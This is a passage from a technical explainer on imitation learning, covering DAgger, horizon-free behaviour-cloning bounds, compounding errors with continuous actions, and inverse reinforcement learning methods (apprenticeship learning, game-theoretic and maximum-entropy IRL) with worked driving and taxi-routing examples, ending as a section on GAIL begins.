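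The improvement depends on how much a single mistake adds to the loss. Let μ be the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. After enough rounds, DAgger's loss is at most μHε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate in states that the learners reached. If a car has drifted half a metre, a good driver who takes the wheel can correct it with little loss, so μ is small and the loss grows only in proportion to the horizon. Next to a cliff, μ can be as large as H, and the guarantee is no better than before.

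Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track floating in space, where a kart can fall off at any point. A human expert supplied the steering. The policy was a linear formula that turned a 25-by-19-pixel image into a steering command five times a second, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. When the policy was trained only on the human's laps, more laps did not help, because they were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds, and never after 15. With SMILe, an earlier interactive method by Ross and Bagnell, it still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

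Fifteen rounds come to about 15,000 labels, or 50 minutes at five labels a second, for one track in one game. The work is also odder than driving, because the expert has to give the right steering for a kart that someone else controls and that doesn't respond to the expert. In a second experiment, on Super Mario Bros., each round required 5,000 labels, and the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. With plain copying, Mario often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped well before reaching them and its recordings never showed Mario pressed up against one. Mario trained with DAgger learned to get free and covered about 3,000 of the roughly 4,250 units in an average stage.

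In a game, a fall costs nothing. With a real car, step 2 means letting a half-trained policy drive.

### Counting trajectories instead of steps

Theory therefore seemed to favour asking the expert over copying, but practitioners mostly kept copying. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) tried to explain this in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* and found that much of copying's theoretical disadvantage came from analysing errors one step at a time.

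The argument starts with an expert that always takes the same action in the same state. A learner that never departs from the expert's actions during a trajectory gets the same return as the expert, and one that does depart loses at most R, the largest possible return. The average loss is therefore at most R times the probability that the learner departs anywhere in a trajectory. This probability is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control, because they act identically until the first departure. The expert's recordings are therefore enough to estimate it, and the calculation doesn't need to account for what happens after that departure.

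The log loss suits this argument because adding up logarithms over a trajectory gives the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence of actions. Minimising it fits complete trajectories. For n demonstrations and a class of M policies, Foster and colleagues proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(expert) − V(learner) ≤ 8R · log(2M/δ) / n

The horizon does not appear. With a million policies and δ = 5 percent, the right-hand side is about 140R/n, so 1,400 demonstrations bring the learner within 10 percent of R, whether each lasts 50 steps or 5,000. The older analysis gave a bound of the order of RH · log(M/δ)/n, which grows with the horizon even when R is fixed. If every step can earn up to 1, then R equals H, and the change is from quadratic growth to linear. (Neural networks form an infinite class, for which the same approach works with a different measure of size.)

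The calculation of the 37 lost steps still holds. With a slip rate of 1 percent per step, 63 percent of 100-step trajectories contain a slip, and a policy that can't recover will do worse as a result. The new result is that, under the right conditions, the number of demonstrations needed to make slips rare over a whole trajectory does not rise with the trajectory's length.

This requires a deterministic expert, a policy class that contains the expert's policy, and policy parameters that are shared across steps, as they are when one network handles the whole task. If each step has its own policy to learn, the log M term itself grows with the horizon.

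The comparison with DAgger turns on μ, which Foster and colleagues call the recoverability parameter. Write Q(s, a) for the average return from taking action a in state s and following the expert from then on. Then

μ = the largest value, over all states and actions, of Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, a)

counting only actions that do worse than the expert's. The table shows how the guaranteed loss scales for a deterministic expert inside the policy class when each step can earn up to 1. It leaves out constants and minor logarithmic terms.

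| Policy class | Copying with log loss | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| One policy shared by all steps, chosen from M | H · log M / n | μH · log M / n |
| A separate policy for each step, each chosen from M | H² · log M / n | μH · log M / n |

Nearly all practical systems fall in the top row, where DAgger has no advantage unless μ is well below 1. Foster and colleagues also proved that in general no method can guarantee a loss below some constant times H/n in that row, even if it can query the expert and μ is 1.

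They tested the prediction on tasks lasting from 50 to 500 steps. These included Walker2d, in which a stick figure walks by controlling its joints, and BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player shoots enemies. The experts were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Each learner started from random weights but had the same layout as its expert, so the policy class was guaranteed to contain the expert. When scores were scaled so that the expert got 1 at every length, the learner's shortfall in Walker2d hardly changed as the task got longer. In BeamRider it shrank slightly, perhaps because longer recordings contain more examples.

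In two other tests, the shortfall did grow with the length of the task. It grew when a small language model had to close a string of brackets in the right order, and grew a little when a car had to dodge obstacles on a grid. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer tasks needing more complex experts, and a rough measure of complexity based on the networks' weights fits that explanation. Imitation therefore avoids the horizon penalty only if the expert's policy doesn't become harder to represent as the task gets longer.

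### When it still pays to ask

The Super Tux Kart result still holds, because a linear formula on 475 pixels cannot reproduce a human driver. When the expert lies outside the policy class, a small unavoidable error at each step can again lead to a total loss of up to RH times its size. The same can happen when a large network imitates a human expert. Nobody can check that the network can represent the person, especially if the person sees or remembers things that the network's inputs leave out.

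Foster and colleagues also constructed cases where interaction helps even though the class contains the expert. In one, the expert's first move is extremely complicated, but any error is easy to repair at the second. A copier has to learn the complicated move, while DAgger can get it wrong and learn the repair. In another, the expert reveals how much worse each alternative action would be, which lets the learner ignore harmless differences, but only if it can ask about states that it reaches itself. In a third, visiting a particular state would show which of two possible experts the learner is dealing with. Neither expert ever goes there, and DAgger doesn't either, so only a learner that explores on purpose benefits. Foster and colleagues describe some of these constructions as contrived, but they expect interaction to help in practice, for reasons that current theory is too coarse to capture.

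Human experts also vary in how they act in the same situation. A driver may overtake a slow lorry one day and wait behind it the next. For such experts, the guaranteed loss shrinks as one over the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed also grows with the square of the horizon again. Questioning the expert doesn't remove this penalty in general, because the lower bound also applies to interactive methods.

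The comparison changes again when the expert's feedback is sometimes corrupted. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), a direct reply to the 2024 paper, studies this case and argues for on-policy distillation, in which the expert gives feedback on the learner's own behaviour. Its lower bound shows that even with this method, some tasks need an amount of data proportional to the horizon.

### Actions measured in degrees

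Foster and colleagues' argument treats each action as either matching the expert's or not. That suits a simulator with five steering choices or a game with nine joystick actions. If the action is a continuous steering angle, however, a policy that outputs 0.4999 where the expert chose 0.5 counts as departing from the expert, although what matters is whether such small errors stay small. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example in which a learner's average distance from the expert falls as 1/n while its chance of an exact match stays at zero.

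Simchowitz and colleagues proved that a learner's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, H, even in a stable system. In such a system, the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, like the swing of a hanging pendulum with friction. They constructed tasks that are stable both when left alone and under the expert's control. In these tasks, any learner whose policy is smooth and deterministic can suffer an error at least proportional to 1.05ᴴ times the error achievable on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. At 100 steps, 1.05ᴴ is about 131. If the system is unstable when left alone, the factor can be 2ᴴ, and no type of policy avoids it.

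The difficulty arises because the expert never strays in some direction, so the data do not show which correction would bring the system back. In a simplified version with a single number, an error x changes at each step according to

next x = ±1.05 · x + u

where u is the learner's correction and the learner does not know whether the sign is plus or minus. Suppose it applies a correction in proportion to the error, u = kx. Choosing k = −1.05 removes the error completely if the sign is plus, but multiplies it by −2.1 if the sign is minus. No choice of k keeps both possibilities below 1.05 in size, so in one of the two systems an initial error of a millimetre becomes at least 13 centimetres after 100 steps. The full proof uses pairs of two-dimensional systems that are stable if left alone. Doing nothing would be safe in either of them, but it would not match the expert in the states that the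 demonstrations do cover.

The result depends only on the kind of policy training produces, so it also applies to methods that infer a reward, as long as they learn only from the expert's data. A learner that knew how the system responds to actions could avoid the problem by choosing only policies that keep the system stable.

Simchowitz and colleagues also ran standard methods on one of their hard but stable systems. As training went on, the learned policies' error on held-out expert data fell but their error when controlling the system rose, so a designer who checked only the held-out data would have seen steady progress. Random control signals did better than every learned policy, because a stable system damps random noise but not a consistent push in the wrong direction.

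A diffusion policy, which produces an action by starting from random numbers and removing the noise in stages, did better than plain cloning. So did *action chunking*, in which the policy chooses several actions at a time, here four or eight, and carries them out before observing the state again. Plain cloning itself does better if the expert's states are spread widely enough around the usual path, for instance because someone adds noise to the controls. Its error then grows only in proportion to the horizon. ALVINN's shifted images served much the same purpose without requiring the driver to weave across the road.

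These are worst cases. Copying still worked over 500 steps in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. Together, the two papers show that success on held-out data is weak evidence that a robot will perform well, and that its performance depends on how that particular robot responds to small errors.

Researchers have begun to explain why these remedies help. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that over H steps, error can grow as 2ᴴ for a policy that looks only at the present state, but with chunks of k actions it grows at most in proportion to (k + 1) raised to the power H/k. Over 24 steps, 2ᴴ is about 17 million, while the expression for chunks of eight gives 9³ = 729. The bound for chunking assumes that the policy can predict the whole chunk well. A policy that decides at every step but bases each decision on an older state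 has exactly the same guarantee. This suggests that chunking helps because a new error does not immediately influence the next action, rather than because the policy makes fewer decisions, which had been the usual explanation. The drawback is a slower response to real surprises, such as a cup that slips.

Another approach is to round continuous actions to a finite list, which makes exact matches possible again. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) analyses this approach and aims to limit the rounding error, which Simchowitz and colleagues showed can also compound exponentially.

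### What copying assumes about the objective

Behavioural cloning does not need a reward function, or the features and weights that would define one. Its training loss measures agreement with the expert, and every guarantee above compares the learner with the expert, however good or bad the expert is. A clone of Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" driver would satisfy the same bounds as a clone of the "nice" one.

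Copying the expert's actions requires no reward function, which is very convenient when nobody can write one down. But it also gives training no information about which mistakes matter. If the driver steered left at two moments and the policy gave that action a 1 percent probability both times, each moment adds 4.6 to the loss, even if one error would put a wheel on the grass and the other would cause a collision. A designer who wants the policy to treat these errors differently has to supply that information, for example by collecting more demonstrations of dangerous moments or by asking the expert how bad each alternative would be.

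The same gap appears when the situation changes. Suppose roadworks close the right lane, which the "nice" driver normally uses. A program with a reward could compare the remaining options and choose the best. A clone has learned only to drive on the right, not whether the expert did so for safety, the law or taste, so its output near the barrier depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) addresses imitation when the environment's response to actions may have changed arbitrarily, and proposes that the learner recognise when it should stop. To continue, a clone would need the expert to demonstrate driving past roadworks.

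## Inferring a reward from the expert and optimising it

A program given the "nice" driver's goal could work out what to do at the roadworks. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) aims to infer that goal from the expert's behaviour as a reward function, which the learner can then optimise in situations the expert never met. Abbeel and Ng noted that the field of reinforcement learning rests on the assumption that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

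An inferred reward can be used to predict how people would act in conditions they haven't faced, which a copy of their past behaviour can't do reliably. Economists were inferring preferences from sequences of choices before machine-learning researchers were, and one of their studies shows this advantage. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes work by Gillingham and colleagues on Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had hardly varied, so past behaviour could not show how people would respond to a cut. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax, then calculated how people with those preferences would act under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon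 dioxide emissions.

### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Stuart Russell raised the problem for machine learning in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), he already saw that an observer can't identify the reward even with perfect information about the best behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) described all the rewards that would explain a given policy and proposed ways to choose among them.

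Their condition is easy to state if the reward depends only on the state. Let V(s) be the expert's average return from state s under some candidate reward. The candidate explains the expert if, in every state,

average V after the expert's action ≥ average V after any other action

In the highway simulator, with its five actions, this gives four inequalities for each state. Any constant reward, including zero, satisfies them all, because V is then the same in every state. Doubling a reward that satisfies them, or adding two such rewards together, gives another that does. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward that most clearly separates the expert's policy from worse ones, which can be found efficiently by linear programming. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) still has to guard against constant rewards, and does so partly by choosing the reward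 under which the demonstrators outperform a known bad policy by the largest margin.

Ruling out constants leaves a less obvious ambiguity called *potential-based shaping*. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ like this:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory, the Φ added at each step cancels the Φ subtracted at the next, leaving only −Φ(first state). This term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

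For example, let Φ be 10 in the right lane and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.99. The change adds 9.9 to the reward for entering the right lane, subtracts 0.1 for each further step there and subtracts 10 for leaving it. If a car starts in the middle lane and never stops driving, the discounted sum of these amounts is zero whatever the car does. Yet someone who read the new reward as a description of the driver would conclude that the driver strongly likes entering the right lane and slightly dislikes being in it.

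Adding a constant to the reward can also be harmless, but *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, points out that the length of the trip must be fixed or otherwise controlled. If a trip ends on arrival, a bonus for every second on the road gives the driver a reason to take longer.

### Matching the expert without knowing the reward

Abbeel and Ng found a way to perform as well as the expert without resolving the ambiguity. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, written R(s) = w · φ(s) for short. The *feature expectations* of a policy, written μ(π), are the average discounted totals of each feature along its trajectories:

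μ(π) = average of [ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

Because the reward is a weighted sum, so is the value of the policy:

V(π) = w · μ(π)

Everything about a policy that affects its value is therefore contained in k numbers, one for each feature. The designer can estimate the expert's numbers by averaging over the demonstrations, and the learner's by running its policy. If the two sets are close, the values must be close too, whatever the weights:

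|V(expert) − V(π)| = |w · (μ(expert) − μ(π))| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(expert) − μ(π)‖

The double bars denote the length of a vector. The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, so the length of w is also at most 1. A policy whose feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's therefore has a value within ε of the expert's.

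To find such a policy, the algorithm alternates between guessing a reward and optimising it:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, calculate its feature expectations, and return to step 2.

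When the loop stops, no permitted reward lets the expert beat all the policies on the list by more than ε. The true reward is permitted, so at least one policy on the list comes within ε of the expert under it. The designer can pick a policy by examining at most k + 1 of them. Alternatively, the agent can use a mixture, choosing a policy by a weighted random draw at the start of each trip and following it until the end.

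Abbeel and Ng gave two versions of step 2. The *max-margin* version solves the same optimisation problem as a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. One group is the expert's single point and the other is the list of policies. The *projection* version needs only simple geometry. It keeps a running point, draws a line from it to the newest policy's feature expectations, and moves the running point to the place on that line nearest the expert's point. The next weights are the vector from there to the expert's point.

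### A worked example

Suppose there are two features, driving in the right lane and tailgating. Multiplying feature expectations by 1 − γ turns them into averages between 0 and 1, which here are shares of driving time. The expert drives in the right lane 80 percent of the time and tailgates 10 percent of the time, which gives (0.8, 0.1). Three policies are available: one never does either, (0, 0); one always does both, (1, 1); and one always keeps to the right lane and never tailgates, (1, 0).

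| Round | Running point | Distance to expert | Weights | Best policy for those weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0.81 | (0.8, 0.1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.49 | (0.35, −0.35) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (0.83, 0.14) | 0.05 | (−0.03, −0.04) | (0, 0) |

The round 1 weights reward tailgating because the expert tailgates more than the starting policy does. They make (1, 1) the best choice, with a score of 0.9 against 0.8 for (1, 0). The point nearest the expert on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is (0.45, 0.45), which has too little of the right lane and too much tailgating. The round 2 weights therefore reward the right lane and penalise tailgating, which makes (1, 0) the best choice. The running point then moves along the line towards (1, 0) and stops at (0.83, 0.14).

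A designer who accepts an error of 0.05 can stop there. The resulting mixture follows (1, 0) on 69 percent of trips, (0, 0) on 17 percent and (1, 1) on 14 percent, so it tailgates about 14 percent of the time. The max-margin version would match the expert exactly after the same three policies, by using them on 70, 20 and 10 percent of trips.

The weights in round 3 penalise the right lane, where the expert spends 80 percent of the time, only because the mixture now spends slightly too long there. Each set of weights describes a remaining difference between the mixture and the expert, and is not an estimate of what the expert wants. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the underlying reward.

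The mixture also reproduces the expert's lapses. Suppose the true reward gives +½ for the right lane and −½ for tailgating. The expert then scores 0.35 and the mixture scores 0.347, close to the expert as guaranteed, while the policy (1, 0) scores 0.5. The algorithm found that policy in round 2 but mixed it with worse ones to match the expert. A designer could choose it from the list, but would be relying on their own view of tailgating, which did not come from the demonstrations.

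### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

As long as the distance to the expert exceeds ε, each round reduces it by at least a fixed proportion. Abbeel and Ng used this to prove that both versions stop after a number of rounds of the order of

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) )

Every round includes a complete reinforcement learning problem, so the number matters. They also proved that, to come within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

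m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. Neither formula contains the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy. Behavioural cloning has to represent the policy itself, whereas here the designer only estimates k averages and leaves the rest to planning. The learner also calculates its averages from the states it reaches itself, so drifting away from the expert's states shows up as a mismatch during training.

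The bound is loose in practice. For 15 features, an error of a tenth of the largest possible return and δ = 5 percent, it requires about 19,000 demonstrations, whereas Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, also with 15 features, used one.

The guarantee also depends on the features. If no weighted sum of them equals the true reward, the extra loss grows in proportion to the largest gap, in any state, between the true reward and the closest weighted sum. Leaving out a feature that barely affects the reward therefore does little harm. But if the designer leaves out a feature for pedestrians, there is no guarantee about how the agent will behave around them, however carefully the expert drove.

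### A grid and five styles of driving

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, where each attempted move had a 30 percent chance of going in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 regions and gave each a 10 percent chance of carrying a reward. The features recorded only which region the agent was in. They compared the algorithm with three ways of copying the expert. The first repeated the expert's action in any square the expert had visited and moved at random elsewhere. The other two applied a single rule throughout each region. One always took the expert's most common action there, and the other chose actions at random, in the same proportions as the expert.

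The IRL method came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while copying needed far more. The two copying methods that used one rule per region never came close, because no such rule can describe a good route through a region. When Abbeel and Ng gave the IRL method the list of regions that carried a reward, but not the size of each reward, it needed even fewer demonstrations.

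The comparison counts only demonstrations, but the algorithm also had an exact model of how the grid responded to each move, and the features that defined the reward. The copying methods used neither. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim, that if a designer already has the right features and a good simulator, very little expert data can be enough to specify the rest of the objective.

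The second experiment used the highway simulator. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each recording. The features were the car's lane or side of the road and the distance to the nearest car in the same lane. The table gives the driver's figure first and the learned policy's second.

| Style | What the driver was trying to do | Time in collision | Time in right lane | Weight on collisions |
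|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Avoid collisions, then prefer the right lane | 0% / 0.01% | 60% / 60% | −0.077 |
| Nasty | Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% / 13.3% | 47% / 58% | +0.234 |
| Right lane nice | Keep right, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% / 0% | 71% / 74% | −0.106 |
| Right lane nasty | Drive off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 6.0% / 5.7% | 29% / 27% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane | Stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars | 6.0% / 5.4% | 0% / 0% | +0.009 |

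The learned policies reproduced each style recognisably, including the ones that hit cars on purpose.

Although the theory guarantees nothing about the weights, they mostly make sense. The last two drivers spent the same share of time in collision, one deliberately and the other through indifference. The algorithm gave collisions a substantial positive weight for the deliberate driver and almost none for the indifferent one. Since the drivers collided equally often, the difference in weights must have come from what else each driver did, such as swerving back onto the road when there was a car to hit.

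Abbeel and Ng could not score the policies because nobody had written down a true reward for any driving style. Instead, they chose the final policy for each style by looking at the candidates. Judging performance therefore still relied on a person's ability to recognise "nice" driving, even though that person could not write a reward for it.

### Beating the expert when the signs are known

Umar Syed and Robert Schapire objected that under such a guarantee the apprentice does nearly as well as the expert "but also almost as badly". Their paper *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) added information about whether each feature is good or bad, which a designer often knows. In driving, for example, most people know that collisions are bad but can't say how many lane changes would be as bad as one collision.

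With every feature turned so that more is better, the unknown weights are all positive or zero, and Syed and Schapire scaled them to add up to 1. They then treated learning as a game. The apprentice chooses a policy, and an opponent chooses the weights that make the apprentice look worst in comparison with the expert:

maximise over π the minimum over w of [ w · μ(π) − w · μ(expert) ]

The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the apprentice compares least well with the expert. The apprentice therefore looks for the policy, or mixture of policies, whose smallest advantage over the expert on any feature is as large as possible.

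This advantage can't be negative. If the opponent had to choose the weights first, the apprentice could respond with the best policy for those weights, which must be at least as good as the expert's. The order of play doesn't change the result of such a game, by von Neumann's minmax theorem.

If the tailgating feature in the worked example is replaced with "not tailgating", the expert's feature values are (0.8, 0.9) and the careful right-lane policy's are (1, 1). The careful policy is better by 0.2 on the first feature and 0.1 on the second. The game's solution is therefore that policy alone, which improves on the expert by at least 0.1 whatever the true weights are.

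Syed and Schapire solve the game in rounds, starting with equal weights. In each round they find the best policy for the current weights, then shift weight towards the features on which that policy compares poorly with the expert. The result is an equal mixture of the policies from all the rounds. The number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with the number of features times that logarithm. If the learner doesn't know how its environment responds to actions, they suggest estimating the responses from the expert's trajectories and treating every rarely tried action as fatal.

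They tested the method in a similar driving simulator, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The projection method reproduced each expert's figures.

| Expert | Expert's driving | Driving learned by the game method |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, indifferent to collisions | Fast, 1.1 collisions per second | Fast, 0.5 collisions per second |
| Bad, trying to crash and leave the road | Slow, 2.23 collisions and 8 departures from the road per second | Medium speed, no collisions or departures |
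| None | (no demonstration) | Medium speed, no collisions or departures |

Learning from the bad expert gave the same result as having no expert, so the demonstration appears to have added nothing. The improvement over that expert came from the signs of the features, which the researchers had written by hand. The fast expert was more competent, yet learning from it produced a car that crashed every two seconds. Because speed might be all that matters, the method must at least match a fast expert's speed, even if that causes collisions.

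A designer who doesn't know whether a feature raises or lowers the reward can include both the feature and its negative. But if every feature appears in both forms, the guaranteed improvement falls to zero and the method goes back to mimicking the expert.

### The least committed explanation

Different behaviours can have the same averages. A driver who tailgates for a tenth of every trip has the same averages as one who tailgates for the whole of one trip in ten. Abbeel and Ng's mixtures behave like the second driver, because they choose a policy once per trip. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule for choosing among the behaviours that match the expert's averages.

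Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads over its possible outcomes. Out of all the distributions over paths with the expert's average feature totals, Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, because it adds no preference beyond what the averages require. When actions have predictable results, that distribution always has the form

P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z

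f is the list of feature totals along the path and θ is the list of weights, so θ · f is the path's reward. Z is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with the same reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. Imperfect expert behaviour is therefore less likely but still possible, which suits real recordings better than a rule that the expert's reward must exceed the alternatives' by a clear margin.

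Training looks for the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. To improve θ, it moves each weight in the direction of

expert's average total − model's average total

for that feature. If taxi drivers cover more motorway miles than the model predicts, the weight on motorway miles goes up. Training stops when the totals match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still applies. When actions have predictable results, the search has no false peaks to get stuck on.

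The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so the algorithm avoids listing them by working backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from each road segment. It uses these sums to calculate a probability for each turn, then works forwards to find how often a driver following those probabilities would use each segment.

Some earlier probabilistic methods assigned probabilities at each turning, so equally good routes could get different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. A method that splits the probability evenly at each turning gives the separate route 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each. These figures can change on the way back, because the routes may divide at different places. The maximum entropy formula gives each route a probability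 of one third in both directions.

### Twenty-five taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS recordings from 25 Yellow Cab drivers, collected over 12 weeks and covering more than 100,000 miles. They divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips and dropped the roughly 30 percent that were too short, too circular or too noisy. Their map of the Pittsburgh area had over 300,000 road segments. They described each route with 22 features, based on the miles driven on different kinds of road and the number of different kinds of turns. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tried to predict the routes of the other 7,403 from their starts and destinations.

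| Method | Average share of the route predicted | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning, a refinement of the margin approach | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turning-by-turning probabilities | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Lowest-cost route using the weights from turning-by-turning training | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

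The maximum entropy model did best on both measures, and the differences were statistically significant but modest. A model that assumes only that taxi drivers want to arrive quickly predicts 72 percent of the route, and learning their preferences adds about six percentage points. The test measures how well the model predicts what drivers do, which is the right test for imitation but doesn't show that the drivers' routes were good.

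Because the model assigns a probability to every route, it can also predict a destination from the first part of a trip. A car heading west is on a very improbable route to anywhere in the east, so the model gives eastern destinations a low probability.

The 2008 formula suits road maps because a turn nearly always leads where the driver expects. When chance affects the outcome, the formula treats randomness in the environment as part of the driver's choice. Suppose a short route crosses a drawbridge that is often raised. The formula favours the path on which the bridge happens to be down, because that path has a high reward, and so makes risking the bridge look more attractive than it is. Rawat and Rust describe this as a risk-seeking bias. Ziebart and colleagues corrected it in 2010 by measuring only the randomness in the agent's own choices, which they called causal entropy. Their formulation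 had become the most popular in IRL, according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

### What it takes to pin the reward down

In the corrected model, the probability of an action depends on Q(s, a), the average return from taking action a in state s and then carrying on as the model predicts:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / sum over all actions b of exp(Q(s, b))

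The economists' model of choice leads to the same formula. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that no recording of states and actions can distinguish the two models, although they explain the expert's variability differently. In the economists' version, people always choose what is best for them at that moment, partly for private reasons the observer can't see, so a taxi driver who takes an unexpected turning has a good reason for it. In the machine-learning version, the choice itself is partly random, so the driver may have taken that turning by chance.

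The expert's variability indicates how much better one action is than another. If a driver in some state steers right nine times as often as left, the formula implies that steering right is worth log 9, or about 2.2, more than steering left. A driver who always took the best action would reveal which action was best, but not how much better it was.

But these are differences in long-run value, of which the reward is only one part. With five actions in each state, there are five unknown rewards but the probabilities give only four independent differences. This leaves one number per state undetermined, which is the potential Φ from earlier. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues with proving that nothing else is undetermined if the observer knows the discount factor and how the environment responds to actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends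 the result to continuous states and actions.

The free number does no harm while the environment stays the same. It can ruin the prediction when the environment changes, which is when a reward was supposed to be better than a copy. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example, a reward defined as

r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

This reward scores each action by the logarithm of how often the expert takes it, and it explains the expert's behaviour perfectly. Under it, every state has a future value of zero. A learner that optimises it in the same model therefore chooses each action exactly as often as the expert did, even if the environment now responds differently. At the roadworks, it would do whatever a clone does. Inferring a reward helps there only if something besides the expert's behaviour rules out rewards like this one.

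Economists usually rule out other rewards that would explain the same behaviour by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state. Kang's example is a model of when to replace bus engines, in which the cost of a new engine is specified and the rest is estimated from the data. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed figure is wrong, the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly but may wrongly predict how that behaviour would respond to a change.

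Better data can also resolve the ambiguity about the reward. Cao and colleagues proved that demonstrations under the same reward are enough if they come from two sufficiently different environments or use two different discount factors. For the "nice" driver, the second environment could be a road with its right lane closed.

Abbeel and Ng's approach restricts the reward to a few features. In a driving task, a reward based only on lanes and distances to other cars can't be set independently for every state and action, so it can't just record the driver's habits. The restriction helps only if the features include what the driver cared about.

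The largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Barnes and colleagues (2024) learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a reward with 360 million parameters, and reported that it improved the quality of recommended routes worldwide by 16 to 24 percent. A map makes the work easier because it shows where each turning leads, so the software can plan a route without driving it. A robot with no model of how its arm will respond has to learn by trial and error, and in Abbeel and Ng's loop it has to do so again for every new guess at the weights.

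## Training against a judge that tells expert from learner

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned why a designer who only wants a policy should need repeated practice to recover a reward first. Their method, GAIL, trains the policy against a classifier, called the discriminator, that tells the expert's behaviour from the learner's. The discriminator supplies a reward for reinforcement learning, as IRL does, but the aim is to match the expert's behaviour, as in copying.

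### How often a policy does what

The *occupancy measure* of a policy, written ρ, is the discounted number of times that it visits each pair of state and action:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) · [ P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + … ]

In the highway simulator, one entry might count how often the car is in the middle lane, close behind another car, and steers right. As with feature expectations, multiplying by 1 − γ gives shares of time, with earlier steps counting for more. The value of a policy is then a sum over all pairs:

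V(π) = sum of ρ(s, a) · r(s, a)

Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same value under every reward that scores state-action pairs. If the measures differ and every reward is between -1 and 1, the values differ by at most the sum of the absolute differences between the measures' entries. Matching occupancy measures is feature matching with a separate feature for every state-action pair. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't cover rewards that depend on pedestrians if the designer forgets to include a feature for them, but this one does as long as the state records where the pedestrians are.

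The guarantee covers only average performance, and Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* that it ignores the expert's attitude to risk. Suppose a gambler can bet £1 on a fair coin in each of two rounds, always bets in the first, and bets again only after a loss. If the state records the round but not the winnings, a learner can match the gambler's occupancy measure by always betting in the first round and betting in the second half the time, regardless of the first result. Both break even on average, but the gambler loses £2 in a quarter of games and the learner in only an eighth. Lazzati and Metelli propose matching the whole distribution of returns instead, which requires a policy that depends on past events as well as the current state.

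### From a reward to a classifier

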